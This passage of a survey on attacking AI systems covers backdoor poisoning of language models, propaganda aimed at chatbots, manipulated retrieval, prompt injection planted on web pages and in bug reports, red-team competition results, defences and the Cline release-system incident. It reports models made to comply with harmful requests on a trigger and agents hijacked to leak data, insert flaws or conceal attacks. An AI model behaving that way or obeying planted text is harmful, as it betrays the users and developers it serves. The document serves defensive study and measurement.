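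In the main experiment, the model produced gibberish when a chosen signal appeared in the prompt and otherwise wrote normally. Souly's team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they made a model switch from English to German and used fine-tuning to make two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, comply with harmful requests that contained the signal. The number of corrupted examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. With Llama, this held even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

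Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They put the documents into the training data themselves, so the documents did not have to be collected by a crawler or pass a filter. They did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and the earlier studies they cite do not settle the question. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. It is also not known whether 250 documents could teach a model more complicated behavior, such as an agent taking a harmful action in one specific situation.

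A criminal would make little money from a model that writes gibberish on cue, though it would embarrass the developer. The experiment removes one reason to think large models are safe from poisoning, which is that an attacker would have to supply a huge amount of text. The attacker still can't see which developer has collected the documents or what happened to them afterwards.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

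Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can help an attack. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 5,000 number sequences written by a copy of the model told to answer only in German. The sequences contained no German words, and each request mentioned the same user name. Afterwards, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean sequences for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned that name, and never otherwise. For Gemma 3 4B, another small model, the rate of German answers rose from 0% to 98.7%.

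Longer training does not explain the change, since the same number of training steps on the corrupted data alone had no effect. The proposed explanation is a simple regression, in which the strength of the learned behaviour is

behaviour = a × task + b × signal

where "task" and "signal" equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. In the corrupted examples both are always present, so the data fix only the sum a + b, and the model tends to credit the behaviour to the task. It then has no reason to speak German in an ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the signal and without the behaviour, which pushes a towards zero. The signal is the only explanation left.

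The effect extended beyond German. The team fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating on tests, paired with an instruction to cheat, and on clean examples paired with an ordinary instruction. The share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the instruction to cheat and barely changed under the ordinary one. Clean data strengthened the poison's effect most when it resembled the poisoned examples, while unrelated data weakened it somewhat.

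These results come mostly from fine-tuning two small language models, with far more than 250 corrupted examples in the main experiment. They still matter to anyone who screens training data, because a company that tests a suspicious batch by itself may find it harmless and then create a backdoor by adding it to the rest. They also suggest a difficulty for outside attackers, who rarely know what else a developer will train on. The same examples can have a strong effect in one training set and none in another, so an attack that worked in the attacker's own tests may have no effect on the developer's model.

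### Artists and Nightshade

Some people publish corrupted data without needing to know who will collect it. Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, alters a picture so that it looks nearly the same to people but teaches an image generator a false association. If enough altered pictures of dogs entered a training set, the generator might draw a cat when asked for a dog.

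Artists use the tool because they object to companies training on their work without permission, so this is operational use. They can roughly choose the effect, but the victim is whichever developer takes the pictures, and they cannot see the result. The case would count as a success in the narrow sense, rather than an attempt, only if somebody showed that a commercial generator had learned a false association from such pictures.

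But Nightshade's main purpose may be deterrence, which poor targeting hinders much less than it hinders fraud. If the risk persuades developers to leave these artists' work alone or pay for it, Nightshade has succeeded without corrupting any model.

### The Pravda network

In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The network, usually called Pravda, mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

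Such an effort makes little sense if the intended readers are human. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots, a tactic that became known as "LLM grooming". In March *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported the results of a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Ten chatbots, asked about 15 false stories from the network, repeated them 33% of the time. The report also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence of intent among people who share the network's aims, though not necessarily among its operators.

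A second study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, researchers in Britain and Switzerland asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one several times. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda did not use it to support the claim, though about a third of those presented it as one side of a conflict between reports.

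All four chatbots were among the ten that NewsGuard had tested, and five of the 13 questions came from its report. But the other eight questions were new, and the two teams judged the answers by different rules, so their figures don't directly contradict each other. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own 416 answers cover only 13 questions, so they provide little evidence of how the chatbots would answer others.

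The more interesting disagreement is over the cause. Alyukov's group attributes the effect to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic finds mainly the propaganda. They sorted the citations of Pravda by type of question:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known false claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
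| Questions taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims found mainly in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

If the network had corrupted the chatbots in general, they argue, its sites should have turned up for all kinds of question.

This is good evidence about web searches but weaker evidence about training, because a citation normally shows that a chatbot found a page while preparing its answer. A model that had absorbed a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anyone. A propagandist can also fill a gap in coverage on purpose, so both explanations can be true. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but consider it unlikely here because Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other media have covered the subject. Lawfare distinguishes between chatbots picking up widely copied falsehoods by accident and deliberate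 attempts to corrupt them, though either could produce the same wrong answer.

If the Pravda network's operators were targeting chatbots, they were attempting operational use on a huge scale. Neither test shows that the network has changed what any model learned. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that it was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which is separate from their training data.

### Pages that a chatbot only retrieves

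Many chatbots now search the web when a user asks about something recent or obscure, and answer from the pages they find. Answering this way doesn't change the model, so it isn't data poisoning, even if every page is false.

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a chatbot's answers can be manipulated without poisoning its training data. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he got both companies' products to name him as the technology journalist who could eat the most hot dogs, by publishing the results of an invented contest on his own little-read website. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the results within 24 hours. Companies don't retrain and release a large model that quickly because of one new web page. Futurism explains that the trick works on questions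 that the model has to look up because the answer isn't in its training data. A post about the case on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog is nevertheless titled *Poisoning AI Training Data*, although the attack didn't depend on changing that data.

Germain's test was a proof of concept on real products, while state propaganda provides cases with real attackers. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. One was the capture of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media reported as taken in July 2026. According to the Index, the village had not been captured. Mistral Large was asked about it eight times and gave answers ranging from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's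 defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, including answers that named the source or expressed doubt. Mistral presented the claim as true in about a third of all its answers (48% of those that repeated it), and Claude in about a fifth (28% of those that repeated it).

Two other tests from the summer of 2026 used less obscure topics. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a study by the British think tank Demos that used claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, leader of the Wagner mercenary group. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran.

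| Test | What the questions covered | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, early 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda | 10 | 33% of answers repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some obscure | 4 | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet | 5 | 16.6% treated the claims as legitimate or endorsed them; 52% rejected them |
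| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent falsehoods, two questions on each | 6 | About 75% debunked them |
| GDI, published October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a source or caveat |

The results vary so widely mainly because the questions and the definitions of failure differ. They can't show whether chatbots have improved or worsened since 2025. The choice of product also matters. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that only developers could use, not ChatGPT. Google called the questions in the NPR experiment rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That is fair, although people who have just seen a strange rumour may well ask such questions.

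Only the NPR test, the most reassuring of the five, compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the short AI summaries above those results did worse than both. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. This fits the idea that bad pages lead to bad answers, but difficult questions could also explain both the sources and the failures.

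Retrieval removes many of the obstacles to poisoning for someone who wants to spread a falsehood. Carl Miller, who worked on the Demos study, points out in *AI Manipulation* that this kind of attack works on the live web without altering the model. The attacker can publish a page, ask a chatbot about it the next day and revise the page if the answer isn't the one they wanted. They choose the topic and the message, and a single page may influence several companies' products at once. They can't choose which users will ask, and on a well-covered topic their page has to compete with reliable ones, which is one reason gaps in coverage are attractive. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research which found that hostile states may be deliberately targeting these gaps.

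Companies already pay specialists in "generative engine optimisation" to make their products appear in chatbots' answers, much as they have long paid for a better position in search results. The practice is lawful, and Miller counts more than 50 firms that sell this service. Demos did not accuse any of them of working for a government, but warned that a hostile state could easily adopt their methods.

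The speed also helps defenders. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, the company's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said that some of its answers had already changed. Neither company had to find a few hundred documents among trillions of words and retrain a model. But blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. When GDI tried blocking a list of 191 sites, they almost vanished from Claude's search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13 out of 34, a difference too small to interpret. Publishing accurate information may do more. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots go wrong more often where reliable sources are scarce, and that fact-checking articles can greatly improve their answers once a model has trained on them.

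## Reliability and planted instructions

An attacker can plant an instruction for an AI system in a web page as easily as a false claim. The attacker gets another try each time a model reads the page, at almost no extra cost, so an instruction that nearly always fails may still be worth planting. Two studies in 2026 searched the public web for such instructions and found thousands, most of them crude. Leading models resist the great majority of planted instructions, although the success rate against a single model can range from 0.1% to more than 9%, depending on the test. The danger depends on how many tries an attacker gets and whether those tries are independent.

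### Per attempt, per victim and per campaign

Suppose a thief emails an office worker whose AI assistant reads incoming mail, and the email contains an instruction to forward confidential files. The attempt succeeds only if the assistant reads the email, follows the instruction and gets the files to the thief. Reliability per attempt is therefore

p = r × f × g

where r is the probability that the model reads the text, f the probability that it then follows the instruction, and g the probability that this achieves the attacker's goal. If the assistant reads half of all emails and follows 2% of such instructions, and the company's other controls stop nine out of ten of the resulting transfers, p is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

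Reliability per victim is the chance that at least one attempt against the same person succeeds. In this example, it is about 0.5% with five emails. Reliability per campaign is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds against anyone the thief writes to. If 10,000 workers receive five emails each, the thief can expect about 50 victims and is almost certain to get at least one, even though each worker's risk is low.

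A benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, usually measures only f. In this example f is twenty times the reliability per attempt, so a benchmark would make the attack look much more effective than it is. A benchmark can also make an attack look less effective than it is, because a real attacker may write a better instruction than any in the test, or tailor one to a particular company.

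### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that records two to three billion web pages a month. A program first looked for typical phrases, but most of the pages it found were false alarms, such as research papers and security articles that quote these instructions to explain them. To filter these out, Google's language model Gemini judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people then checked the results. The human check could correct false alarms, but it could not recover pages that used unfamiliar wording or that Gemini had wrongly dismissed.

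Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Some authors wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors, and other site owners tried to keep AI systems away or waste their computing time. A few instructions aimed to steal data or delete files. Google thought the destructive ones were unlikely to work, and most of the people who wrote them seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

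Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, while one from 250 to 330 would be hard to explain that way. Even a large rise would mean less if it came from one author copying the same text onto many pages.

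The archive leaves out most social media, pages behind a login and sites that block automated visitors. It also contains no private email, the route used for EchoLeak. Like Unit 42's collection of malicious pages, the scan recorded attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. Google expects attacks to increase in number and quality, because more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and attackers can use AI agents to cut costs.

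The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two searches. Forcepoint also found attempts at financial fraud, including a page with full details of a PayPal transaction for any AI agent able to make payments. Neither company saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments.

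### Counting the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues provided the numbers missing from Google's account. They searched about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025 for 3,963 phrases. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added results from Censys and Shodan, search engines that find internet-connected servers, including some that no other page links to.

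| Source | Matches | Confirmed instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| Total, without duplicate hosts | 31,206 | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

More than half of the matches in Common Crawl were false alarms. The researchers grouped similar matches, inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless cases looked like, and then reviewed the rest, individually where necessary. They counted a passage only if it served as an instruction to an AI system, rather than as a quotation or explanation. Two reviewers divided the material and cross-checked samples of 200 entries from each share. They accepted about half of the final total automatically because those matches were in technical data, where articles and tutorials do not normally appear.

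Only the Common Crawl figures show how common planted instructions are, because the researchers used the other two sources specifically to find more examples. About one Common Crawl page in 124,000 contained planted instructions. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across one roughly every four months.

The instructions also had little to do with theft. The table shows their apparent purposes, and some instructions appear under more than one.

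| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

In 78% of cases, the site's operator had planted the instruction, usually to interfere with programs that copy the site's pages. This is operational use, and it makes up most of the recorded cases on the open web. Criminals looking for money or secrets account for very few of them.

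54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. Forcepoint had read this kind of repetition as a sign of organisation, but Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination, and site owners may have copied text they saw elsewhere. The repetition should help defenders, who can cover most known cases by recognising a few dozen templates. The search method may also explain some of the repetition, because searching for known phrases tends to find texts that resemble each other.

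The researchers describe their total as a lower limit. They could have missed instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. A site could also show a planted instruction only to particular AI agents and send a harmless page to Common Crawl. This kind of search is therefore least likely to find the most carefully targeted attacks.

### Testing 13 models on real pages

The same team tested whether models follow the instructions it had collected. The researchers picked 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms, making 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every answer.

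| Form of the page | Instruction followed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Across all forms, models followed the instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%, and three small models accounted for 50 of these. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received plain text. For the other groups of models, the plain-text rate was between 2.4% and 3.4%.

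Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the page's structure. Most of the instructions were hidden from human visitors, and the page's code contains signs of this. Converting the page to plain text removes those signs, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

Part of the apparent protection came from failed trials. The two longest forms often exceeded the amount of text a model could process, and a model that produces no summary can't follow a planted instruction. But failures don't explain the whole difference, because even among trials with usable answers, models followed the instruction only about 1.4% of the time for page code. The rate for snapshots was similarly low, although few snapshot trials failed.

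An experiment like this measures f but not the other two probabilities. The models had no tools, and following an instruction could mean something as harmless as writing the summary in German. An agent with different tasks, safeguards and instructions could be more or less vulnerable.

The commercial models identified the planted instruction in 25% of trials and the small models in 5%. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

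### A hundred readings

If a model follows a planted instruction with probability f each time it reads one, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one success in n readings is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table applies this to the lowest and highest rates in the experiment and to a rate of 1% between them.

| Rate per reading | 10 readings | 100 readings | 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
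| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8% | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even a 1% success rate, which looks low in a benchmark, means that an attacker with 100 readings is more likely than not to succeed at least once. Cutting the rate to 0.2% helps a lot when the target faces ten readings, but much less when the attacker can arrange 1,000.

How long an agent takes to read 100 pages with planted instructions depends on whether someone is targeting it. An agent that browsed 1,000 random pages a day would need about 34 years to encounter that many. But an attacker who emails a chosen company, or posts where its agents regularly look, does not have to wait for a random visit. The scarcity of planted instructions on the web is therefore some reassurance to ordinary users of AI search, but little to a company that someone has decided to attack.

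### Shared models and updates

The formula assumes that each reading is independent of the others. But thousands of companies use the same few models, so their assistants tend to react to the same text in similar ways.

Suppose an attacker sends the same email, containing a planted instruction, to 1,000 assistants, and the average success rate is 1%. The expected number of victims is ten whether or not the assistants respond independently. If they do, about ten will follow the instruction, and the attacker is almost certain to get at least one. If they all use the same model and always react identically, there is a 99% chance that none will follow it and a 1% chance that all of them will.

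Most real cases should fall between these extremes. If the success rate varies between texts or models, using the average rate in the formula overstates the chance of at least one success. The formula also doesn't show that an attack could have many victims at once, which may worry the provider of a popular assistant more than a single theft.

Defenders can also cut the series short. At a rate of 1%, a company that blocks a text for all its customers after 20 readings reduces the chance of a success from 63% to 18%. Warnings could help even more if somebody acted on them. Suppose that 1% of readings succeed, another 25% produce a warning, and the first warning leads the provider to block the text everywhere. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the block is

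0.01 / (0.01 + 0.25) ≈ 4%

even if the attacker has unlimited readings. The 25% is close to the rate at which commercial models recognised the instructions in the experiment. However, a warning in one user's summary may never reach the provider, and an attacker can replace a blocked text with a new one.

Model updates can make a planted instruction more or less likely to work, and the instruction often stays online as models change. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction. An instruction that failed against last year's models may work against this year's, so a measured success rate can become outdated even if the attack stays the same.

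### What current models resist

The instructions planted on the open web were mostly crude and fixed, so they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 participants tried about 272,000 times to mislead 13 models into harmful actions, such as leaking data or inserting a flaw into a program.

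Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants misled Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation into which they were inserting their text, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could revise the text after each failure. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for a single exchange. But in nearly all scenarios an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also showed no sign of the attack, which lowered the rates. A thief who needs only one payment may not care whether the victim notices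 afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, concealed or not, in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate.

The competition team also retried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had misled Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model, which suggests that the models share weaknesses. Yet many attacks failed when the team repeated them on the same model they had misled before, so one success does not show that an attack is reliable, even against that model.

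In September 2026, Anthropic published more recent figures in its system card (a report on a new model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan tested the model with 1,804 attacks selected from its competitions. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, the lowest success rate for 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. For some requests, a safety filter passed the task to an older Claude model, as it would for customers, but that model resisted the attacks about equally well.

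The attacks in this benchmark could not adapt to the model. The system card warns that such tests can give "a false sense of security", so it includes a second test, in which an automated attacker had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The attacker did not adapt further to the new models, but made 200 attempts in each scenario. The safeguards in the table are separate programs that check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. All three models used extended reasoning. The last column shows how many scenarios would have failed if all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed.

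| Model | Added safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 7 |

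Fable 5.1 resisted attacks better than any other model on the fixed benchmark, but did much worse than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 against the practised attacker in the coding test. Attacks in that test succeeded against Fable 5.1 more than three times as often as against Opus 5. The two tests used different scenarios, so the attacker's practice may not explain the whole difference, but the results show that a success rate depends on the test as well as the model.

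The last two columns also show that real attempts are far from independent. With safeguards, all 4,400 attempts against Fable 5.1 in 22 scenarios failed. In the other 18 scenarios, about 4.6% of attempts succeeded, more than twice the overall average. A company would need to know which group its own use of the model resembles, which the average does not show.

Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the details of their target and that repeated attempts increase the risk of discovery. Evtimov and colleagues made a similar argument about image classifiers in 2020. The argument is weaker for planted instructions when an attacker can buy the same assistant and practise on it without alerting anyone, as Skylight did with Cylance's virus scanner. However, the victim's version may have different instructions and tools.

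How often planted instructions succeed depends as much on the kind of task as on the model. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the success rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, ten would have been enough to pass 78.6%.

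*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from October 2026, resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones in OpenAI's test. About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded. This rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because such rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks and scenarios. The gap between the direct and indirect results is more informative, since agents that read emails and web pages mainly face indirect injections.

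These results go out of date quickly. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and attackers improve their methods too. PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security and so benefits from such results, but they agree with the developers' own published tests, none of which found a leading model that resisted every attack in every setting.

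### Whether developers can remove the flaw

Developers have made measurable progress. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated the successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been part of the competition. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on its predecessor in each of its prompt injection tests, though the improvement in the coding test was small, from 9.70% to 9.26% without safeguards. Some of this progress may be specific to known attacks.

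More capable models are not automatically more resistant. Across the 13 models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between resistance and scores on a difficult science test, and it could have been due to chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. This suggests that developers can improve resistance if they work on it, but can't expect the problem to disappear as models become more capable.

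In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams on the web and wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers might never be able to prevent it as thoroughly as SQL injection, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. The agency therefore advised organisations to reduce the likelihood and consequences of an attack instead of counting on a complete fix.

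The progress and the pessimism are compatible, because a developer can reduce attacks' success rate from 5% to 0.1% without being able to guarantee that the next attack will fail. A proper fix for SQL injection makes further attempts of the same kind useless, whereas each improvement to a language model makes successes rarer, and attackers can respond with more or better attempts. The remaining disagreement is about whether developers can make successful attacks rare enough not to matter, and the answer will differ between an assistant that summarises news and one that controls a bank account.

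A common defence is to collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a study that shows how this can fall short. Researchers in Canada, China and Sweden used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on attacks not used in their training.

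The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. At its weakest, it failed in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words, so the model learned to resist those and little else. A developer who reports training on thousands of attacks may therefore have covered only a few weaknesses.

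The same researchers then rewarded the attacking tool for finding new kinds of attack, and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on a public benchmark succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. The model also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%, so it had not become safer merely by refusing to work. But attackers who revised their texts over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The method greatly reduced the flaw but did not remove it, at least in the small models the researchers tested.

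Developers can also combine defences. Anthropic's coding product checks incoming material for planted instructions and separately checks the actions the model is about to take, so an attack has to get past both. If each check misses 2% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.04% get through. If both miss the same attacks, 2% still get through. Two checks that rely on similar language models may well share weaknesses, so a developer should measure how often both fail together instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

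One advantage of checking actions rather than text is that the check can follow fixed rules. A program that blocks all payments to unknown accounts will do so regardless of any planted text, provided the attacker cannot change the rule. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences of this kind, which restrict what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from controlling which actions it takes. These defences make an agent less flexible, so a user who wants it to pay a new supplier will have to approve the payment or relax the rule.

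## Permissions and hijacked agents

A planted instruction can do only as much harm as the system that follows it is able to do. An assistant that only summarises web pages may produce a bad summary, which its user can ignore. If it can also send money, an attacker can use the same weakness to empty an account. Prompt injection grew from a nuisance into a means of theft between 2023 and 2026, mainly because companies gave language models access to code, files and money.

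### What a system may read and do

The possible harm depends on what the system is allowed to read and do, and on who can send it text. For example, anyone can send text to an assistant that sorts a company's incoming email. If the assistant can only move messages between folders, an attacker can do little more than get an advertisement moved to a more prominent folder. If it can also read the company's contracts and send email, the attacker may get it to send them a contract.

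In June 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. EchoLeak relied on all three. Stealing money doesn't always require all three, since an agent that reads strangers' text and makes payments may lose its owner's money even if it has no access to private data.

The average loss from one attempt is

expected loss = p × h

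where p is the reliability per attempt and h the harm that a success causes. Suppose an agent controls $150,000 and an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The expected loss is $150. If a separate program limits the agent to $100 a day, the attack could succeed a hundred times as often and the expected loss would still be at most $10. Model developers can reduce p, but the company that deploys the agent largely determines h.

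### Early cases with little at stake

In February 2023, within days of Bing Chat's launch, the Stanford student Kevin Liu got it to reveal Microsoft's confidential instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine. The leak was embarrassing, but the chatbot could only search the web and write answers, and the instructions were the only secret it had access to. A developer can prevent harm from this kind of leak by leaving out of the instructions anything that would be damaging if made public.

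Job applicants who hide instructions in their CVs have more to gain, because a recruiter's software may decide whether a person reads the application. In October 2025 the New York Times reported an estimate by Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, that about 1% of the CVs it had processed in the first half of the year contained hidden instructions. This rate is far higher than on the public web, probably because an applicant knows that software will read the CV and loses little if the trick fails.

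In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries. One author defended the text as a trap for referees who broke the rules by letting AI write their reviews. The defence is weak, because a request for praise helps the author without exposing the referee's use of AI.

Reducing permissions would not have helped much in either case. A program that ranks applicants must be able to rank them, and a higher rank is what the attacker wants. The employer can instead check whether the file contains text that a human reader would not see, and have a person make the decision. These controls take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

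### How a bug report reached Cline's release system

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file an "issue", usually a bug report or a request. On 21 December 2025 they added a tool based on Anthropic's model Claude to read each new issue and write a first response. The tool could also run commands on the temporary machine GitHub provided for it.

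The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that a stranger could use the text of an issue to make the tool run a program of their choice. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that this could eventually give the attacker the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

An attacker could reach much more through the tool than its permissions suggested. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the tool could read the code but not change it, and could write only to issues. Willison (2026) points out that it had no access to the secrets needed to publish a release. But it shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the separate process that published a test version every night. An attacker who controlled the tool could leave altered files in the cache for that process, which did have the secrets. The credentials for publishing test versions also worked for ordinary releases.

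The main events took place over two months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the AI tool |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately; three later attempts to reach Cline also bring no substantive reply |
| 28 January | An unknown person files an issue that contains a planted instruction |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release process fails in unusual ways |
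| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the tool within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong publishing token |
| 10 February | Someone writes to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials |
| 11 February | Cline says that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses the old token to publish an unauthorised version, which stays available for eight hours |

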